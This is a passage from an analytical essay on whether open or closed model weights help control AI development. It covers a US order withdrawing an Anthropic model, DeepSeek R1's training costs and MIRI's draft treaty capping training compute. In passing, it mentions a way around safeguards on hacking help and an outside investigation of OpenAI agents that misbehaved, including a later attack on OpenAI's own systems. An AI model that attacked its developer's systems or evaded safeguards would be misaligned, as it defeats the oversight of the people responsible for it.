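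The government seems to have been concerned about a way to bypass the safeguards that limit Fable 5's help with hacking. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, offered the same ability. About 100 security specialists signed a letter asking the government to reverse the order, because it had taken the best models away from people defending computer systems. The Chinese company Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 the day after the shutdown, which it cited as proof that customers can't rely on American models.

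On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 was available again the next day. The government had also asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners at first, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

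This is the clearest evidence that closed weights make a model easier to withdraw. If Fable 5 had been as dangerous as the government feared, and no other model had offered the same help, those hours would have been valuable.

It is weaker evidence of public control, because a few officials used the power in secret and neither customers nor voters could judge whether they had a good reason. Just Security notes that some people suspected the government of singling out Anthropic, which the Department of War had labelled a supply chain risk in February. A government can use the same power against a dangerous model or a company it dislikes, and without published rules outsiders can't easily tell which has happened.

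The power to withdraw a model also makes its users vulnerable. A business that had built its work around Fable 5 lost it overnight through no fault of its own. Having several closed suppliers would help, since Anthropic's customers could move to OpenAI, but an order could cover all of them, whereas nobody else can turn off a model that a user has downloaded. Brookings also warns that if a handful of closed developers dominate, they may come to influence the officials who are supposed to regulate them.

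### Whether outsiders can check

The public can control a closed-weight developer only if someone outside the company can find out what it is doing. The METR and Redwood investigation is one of the best examples of this so far, but it depended heavily on OpenAI's cooperation.

Three researchers spent six days in total at OpenAI's offices. They received about 1,300 full records of agents' actions and reasoning, far more than a customer or regulator would normally see. They took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models. But OpenAI set the dates they could examine, which excluded the first signs in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. Their remit also excluded OpenAI's handling of the incident. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report, though the researchers say they disclosed any important cuts in it.

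Wijk and colleagues also knew that a report that embarrassed OpenAI might discourage other developers from inviting investigators. They say this influenced some of their editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

METR has since called for independent investigations with much deeper access. According to The Decoder, these would examine whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work, and a full investigation could take weeks or months. Auditors can do this on the developer's own machines without the weights being published, but the developer has to let them in, as OpenAI did voluntarily.

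## Whether closing or releasing weights could prevent AGI

Preventing AGI would require every company and government able to build it to hold back. Some people hope keeping weights closed would stop AGI or at least slow it down. Others think released weights make any halt impossible to enforce, or that releasing them would keep any one company or government from controlling AGI. Any of these claims could be right while the others are wrong.

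### Openness and the race to build AGI

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), asked how openness would affect the last stages of a race to build superintelligent AI. By openness he meant publishing source code, algorithms and scientific ideas promptly. His definition doesn't mention weights, but much of the argument carries over to them. It goes roughly like this:

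1. Software and ideas cost almost nothing to copy, so whatever one developer publishes soon reaches the others.
2. Once developers share the same methods, they differ mainly in computing power and data.
3. More of them will therefore be close to the front when someone is about to succeed.
4. A leader with rivals close behind can't pause to make its AI safe without losing the lead.
5. It also can't afford a safety measure that makes its AI less effective.

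Bostrom imagines safety work that takes six months and can begin only when the rest of the AI is finished. A developer with a year's lead could do this work and still be first, but one with a two-month lead couldn't. Having more rivals also makes it more likely that one will go ahead without safeguards. If each of $n$ rivals independently has a 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.9^n$, which is 27% for three rivals and 88% for twenty.

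He was less sure that openness would make AI arrive sooner. Sharing saves developers from repeating each other's work, but companies may invest less in research if competitors can copy the results for free. He expected a modest effect on speed and worried more about how close the race would be.

The main reply is that secrecy could concentrate power over AGI. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, said in 2015 that the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible" with AI. After reading an early version of Bostrom's paper, Krakovna wrote in *Clopen AI* (2016) that many people were justifiably afraid of concentrating the power to create AGI and choose its values. She wanted to decide separately for each aspect of AI research whether it should be open or closed. Bostrom accepted that openness makes it less likely that a small group will take control.

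By 2026 his argument was harder to use in defence of closed weights, because the leading labs kept their strongest models closed and the race between them was still close. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a race in which any lab that slowed down alone would put itself at a disadvantage. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the industry "may have to pace the rate of AI development". Openness may make a race closer, but keeping weights closed doesn't give the leading lab a large enough margin to pause.

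### What released weights give another developer

A developer can use someone else's released model as a starting point, train another model on its outputs, or do research on it. DeepSeek's R1 shows how much a starting point can help.

DeepSeek started with its existing base model, V3, and improved its reasoning through reinforcement learning. The model attempted problems whose answers a computer could check, and each update made successful attempts more likely. This raised its score on a 2024 American mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). The resulting model, R1-Zero, gave answers that were hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek then made R1 by adding worked examples and more rounds of training.

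The company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives the computing involved:

| Stage | Chips and time | Chip-hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Zero | 512 chips for about 198 hours | 101,376 |
| R1 | 512 chips for about 80 hours | 40,960 |
| Preparing examples | Not broken down | 5,000 |
| Total | | 147,336 |

Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that R1 cost the equivalent of $294,000 to train, on top of about $6 million for its base model, V3. DeepSeek published V3's weights, so another developer could download the base model and pay only for the further training.

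But the $294,000 covers only part of the cost of developing R1. Dividing it by the 147,336 chip-hours gives almost exactly $2 an hour, which looks like a rental price. That leaves nothing for salaries, failed experiments, the trials that DeepSeek first ran on a smaller model, or earlier research. Epoch AI points out that the base model used an attention design from DeepSeek's previous generation, which may have helped it achieve high quality at a low running cost. A newcomer would also have needed to know the training method. DeepSeek published much of that too, which is openness in Bostrom's sense.

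*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes how DeepSeek then used R1 to prepare about 800,000 examples and fine-tuned smaller open-weight models from the Qwen family on them. DeepSeek also made versions based on Meta's Llama. The resulting models outperformed small models that DeepSeek had tried to train directly with reinforcement learning, and the two largest beat OpenAI's o1-mini on some coding and mathematical tasks. A closed model's answers can also be used to train other models, as the accusations of distillation against Chinese labs suggest, but its developer can ban the accounts that collect them, while nobody can cut off a person who runs R1 on their own hardware.

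Other researchers then built on the students. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Small LLMs* (2025) took the smallest one, with 1.5 billion weights, and trained it further on four graphics processors within 24 hours, using Hugging Face's public reconstruction of R1's training code. Without public weights, a team with four processors could hardly have done this kind of research.

None of this gives a small team what it would need to lead, because it would still lack the thousands of chips required to train a larger model and any methods the developer has kept secret. The models distilled from R1 were catching up with models that already existed. A developer that wants to build the first AGI has to go beyond every available model, so public weights help it much less than they help developers that are trying to catch up.

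Closing weights couldn't stop AGI. If every developer had stopped publishing weights in 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still have had their own models, staff and chips, and DeepSeek would still have had V3. Developers who depend on other people's weights would have fallen further behind. That might have eased competitive pressure on the leaders a little, or raised their profits and let them invest more. Nobody seems to have measured either effect, so the claim that closing weights would noticeably slow AGI remains unproven.

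### Whether chips matter more than openness

Dario Amodei thinks computing power is a better place to intervene than weights. In his Anthropic statement of July 2026, he relies on scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably with more computing power used in training. China can make only a limited number of advanced chips, so he concludes that it can't build more powerful models than the United States without American chips, whatever anyone does with weights. Distillation partly gets around the chip limit because it takes much less computing power than training from scratch. In his view, it can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the frontier, but not past it.

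He gives no figures for computing power. The gap of a few months between open and closed models fits his account, since most leading open-weight models are Chinese, but it could have other explanations. R1 is mixed evidence. DeepSeek trained it on H800s, chips Nvidia designed to comply with American export limits, and it reportedly matched OpenAI's o1 on many reasoning tests. The limits therefore didn't prevent DeepSeek from catching up with a model released a few months earlier, though they may have prevented it from getting ahead.

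Better algorithms can make up for a shortage of chips. According to a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. A developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power could then match the leader's present model after

$$\frac{\ln 10}{\ln 3} \approx 2.1 \text{ years}$$

By then the leader would have better algorithms as well as ten times as many chips. Steady progress that everyone shares therefore lets followers reach capabilities that were once at the frontier, but it doesn't change who is ahead.

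A sudden advance that one developer keeps secret would weaken Amodei's argument more. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, cut the operations required by a factor of 7.2. A developer that kept a discovery of that size secret could almost cancel out a tenfold disadvantage in chips. Amodei is probably right that chips usually matter more than openness, but the next such discovery may happen in a country without many chips.

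His argument is also about who gets to AGI first. Keeping chips out of China wouldn't stop an American company from building AGI. To prevent it, governments would have to limit the use of chips everywhere, including in their own countries.

### A draft agreement to halt large training runs

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted rules for halting the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at all intellectual tasks. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants such a halt, and they want it to begin before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) similarly proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would block training above a critical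 level of compute through licences, export controls or restrictions on the hardware itself.

Scher and colleagues think a pause by one country alone wouldn't achieve much. They estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused together and ignored everyone else, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. So they propose that both countries lead a coalition that would try to bring in the rest of the world and could use sanctions, or stronger action if necessary, against anyone who kept going.

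The main limits are as follows, with an H100 being a common AI chip made by Nvidia:

| Activity | Proposed rule |
| --- | --- |
| Training a new model with more than $10^{24}$ operations | Prohibited |
| Training with $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ operations | Inspectors must approve the run, which may use only listed techniques |
| Further training of a model made before the agreement | Prohibited above $10^{23}$ operations |
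| Training with fewer than $10^{22}$ operations | Free |
| Keeping the equivalent of more than 16 H100s together | Only at a declared and monitored site |
| Research on better general training methods or more efficient AI chips | Monitored or prohibited |

The rules depend on chips being easier to find than files. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine needed to make them. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would own that many. Training a model with $10^{24}$ operations on 16 H100s would take two years.

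Scher and colleagues accept that stopping people from using weights that are already public is "not feasible". They count between 50 and 100 models that had exceeded $10^{24}$ operations by mid-2025. But they think governments could prevent large modifications, so they set a separate, lower limit on further training.

That limit may be the hardest one to enforce. By their own figures, 16 H100s take 7.3 days to perform $10^{22}$ operations, so they could perform $10^{23}$ in 73 days. Someone could therefore make a prohibited change to a public model in that time, using a set of chips small enough to escape monitoring. The limit might also allow quite large improvements. If DeepSeek's chips ran at half their top speed, the 80-hour run for R1 used about $7 \times 10^{22}$ operations, below the limit, and the run for R1-Zero used about $1.8 \times 10^{23}$, above it. Inspectors could still refuse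 to approve a run like R1's if they knew about it.

The draft would at least make the largest public models harder to run secretly. At four bits per weight, Kimi K3 takes up about 1,400 gigabytes, slightly more than the combined memory of 16 H100s.

A government that can find the chips used for training can block the next large model even if millions of people have copies of the last one, so a halt on training is still enforceable after weights are released. The halt would just start from a higher level of capability, because nobody could take back the models people had already downloaded.

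This conclusion would change if a released model could do AI research by itself. Chips used for training have to exchange data very quickly, so inspectors could restrict a data centre to running existing models by allowing only slow connections between its chips. They would find it much harder to tell whether a model is being used for customer service or to invent a better training method. Scher and colleagues also rely on the fact that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research they want to restrict. A government can keep track of that many people, but not of everyone with a copy of a model that has the same skills.

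In August 2025 they thought that existing models didn't seem clearly capable enough for this to matter. A year later there was more reason to doubt that. Willison mentions that Kimi K3 had designed a chip to run a very small model built on K3's architecture. This doesn't show that K3 can replace a team of engineers, but chip design is on the draft's list of restricted research, and no agreement could now take K3 away from people who have downloaded it. The case for acting before release is therefore strongest for models that are good at AI research, whether or not they can help with weapons.

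### A training cap and a public model

A cap on training also has to deal with models that exceeded it before it existed. Suppose a government sets a cap of $10^{25}$ operations. A public model took $3 \times 10^{25}$ to train, and a company downloads it and adds another $5 \times 10^{24}$. Whether the company breaks the law depends on how the government counts:

| Counting rule | Comparison | Result |
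| --- | --- | --- |
| The new run alone | $5 \times 10^{24}$ against $10^{25}$ | Passes, at half the cap |
| All training so far | $3.5 \times 10^{25}$ against $10^{25}$ | Fails, at 3.5 times the cap |
| A separate cap on further training, a tenth of the main one as in MIRI's draft | $5 \times 10^{24}$ against $10^{24}$ | Fails, at five times the cap |

Counting only the new run creates a loophole. Six companies could each add $5 \times 10^{24}$ operations to the same model, one after another, and publish the result each time. Every run would pass, though together they would double the model's original training. None of the companies would count as a new provider under the European Union's rules either, because each run is at most a sixth of the original training.

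Counting all past training would close the loophole but prohibit too much. The public model was over the cap before the company trained it further, so even a hospital that fine-tuned it on a few hundred medical records would break the law. The government would also need to know how much computing the original developer used, which may not be public.

A separate cap lets the hospital go ahead and stops the company. It still allows a chain of smaller runs unless the government adds up all the training done on the model since the cap began. Weights contain no reliable record of their training, so the government would have to get this information from the chips' owners. MIRI's draft comes close to providing it, because inspectors would have to approve each run above $10^{22}$ operations and could refuse one that continued an earlier run.

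Enforcement would be uncertain even with a good counting rule. At the speeds Scher and colleagues assume, the company in this example would need about 580 H100s to add $5 \times 10^{24}$ operations in 100 days. They think authorities could easily find a site with 10,000 chips, might find one with 1,000, and would struggle to find one with fewer than 100, so the company might or might not get caught.

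The public model gives the company a real advantage, since nobody could lawfully train an equivalent from scratch. But the advantage wouldn't last if research continued. With operations falling by a factor of three each year, a model that takes $3.5 \times 10^{25}$ today would fit under the cap after

$$\frac{\ln 3.5}{\ln 3} \approx 1.14 \text{ years}$$

or about 14 months, without anyone's weights. After four years, the same cap would allow a model as capable as one that takes $8.1 \times 10^{26}$ operations now. This is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as training. A government that capped training, banned the release of weights and left research alone would mostly be buying time.

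### What "Pacing the Frontier" asks for

MIRI's draft sets detailed limits, but MIRI admits that it has no political support. "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July 2026, has support but lacks detailed limits. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed it, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

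The signatories warn that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they don't call for a stop or a pause. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the full text, which contains no limit on training, no guidance on when to use the tools, and no mention of weights.

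OpenAI endorsed the statement and said it hoped to work on these tools with other labs and "the open-source community". A few days earlier, it had signed the open letter in favour of open weights. These positions are compatible, because a government could slow the training of new models and still let developers publish the ones they have. But a scheme for pacing frontier development would have to include the companies that publish weights. If it covered only American closed labs, Moonshot and DeepSeek could catch up while those labs waited, as in MIRI's estimate of the effect of a pause by the United States alone.

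Nate Soares of MIRI called the statement decent by the standards of 2024 but thought it played down the danger. He objected that it treats AI as a good thing that needs a little extra care, and that "security measures" would be useless against an AI that could rapidly improve itself. Thezvi replied that the vague wording had allowed so many people to sign. That is a reasonable defence of a petition, but because the wording is vague, the signatures don't show how many of these employees would accept a training cap, inspections, or any restriction on releasing weights.

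### Whether release stops one actor from controlling AGI

Releasing weights can prevent a monopoly on AGI only if the AGI's developer releases them or somebody else releases a model that is nearly as good. If a company kept its AGI secret, public copies of a weaker model such as Kimi K3 would not reduce that company's power. In late 2026 the strongest models were all closed, so the protection against a monopoly came from competitors being only a few months behind.

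Even with a lead of only a few months, the first developer of AGI could get much further ahead of everyone who relied on public weights if AGI sped up its research enough. Suppose a company with a four-month lead builds an AGI that makes its research ten times faster. By the time a competitor builds the same thing, the company will have made 40 months of progress at its old pace. Nobody knows whether AGI would speed up research that much.

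Even if the developer published the AGI, people wouldn't share its power equally. If an AGI needed 64 chips, the minimum that Moonshot recommends for K3, a university with that many could run one copy, and a company with 100,000 chips could run more than 1,500. Bostrom argued in 2017 that when everyone has the same software, influence depends more on computing power, and so on existing wealth and political power. Some people may prefer that to control by whichever lab happens to make a breakthrough, but it isn't the broad distribution of power that Musk described.

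Bostrom thinks openness could help a small group take control in one case, where AGI needs only one more idea and few chips. Open research would then let a tiny team add that idea to everyone else's work. If research were closed, each group would have to make all the discoveries itself, which would strongly favour large organisations. Scaling laws make this case less likely, but the 7.2-fold gain from the transformer is a reason not to rule it out.

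Bostrom gives two reasons to doubt that many AIs in different hands would keep one another in check, an answer supporters of release might give. AIs built from the same published model could all have the same flaw, so they might fail together. Competition among many AIs also doesn't ensure that any of them will protect people. He points out that competition among early modern humans did nothing for the other human species that lived alongside them.

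Spreading AGI widely would also make it harder to prevent disasters that a single careless owner could cause. If AGI could be used to design a virus that nobody could defend against, everyone with a copy would have to refrain from doing so. Bostrom thinks it may be easier to reach an agreement when fewer actors hold the most advanced AI. Releasing weights therefore makes control by one actor less likely, provided the released models are close to the best, but it also makes a coordinated halt harder because more actors would have to agree to it.

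An enforced halt would concentrate power differently. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would form the initial governing council, each with a veto. They could decide who may train large models and what research is legal. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse this power, but argue that the present course is worse because it could leave perhaps one to ten people at a private company in control of superintelligence.
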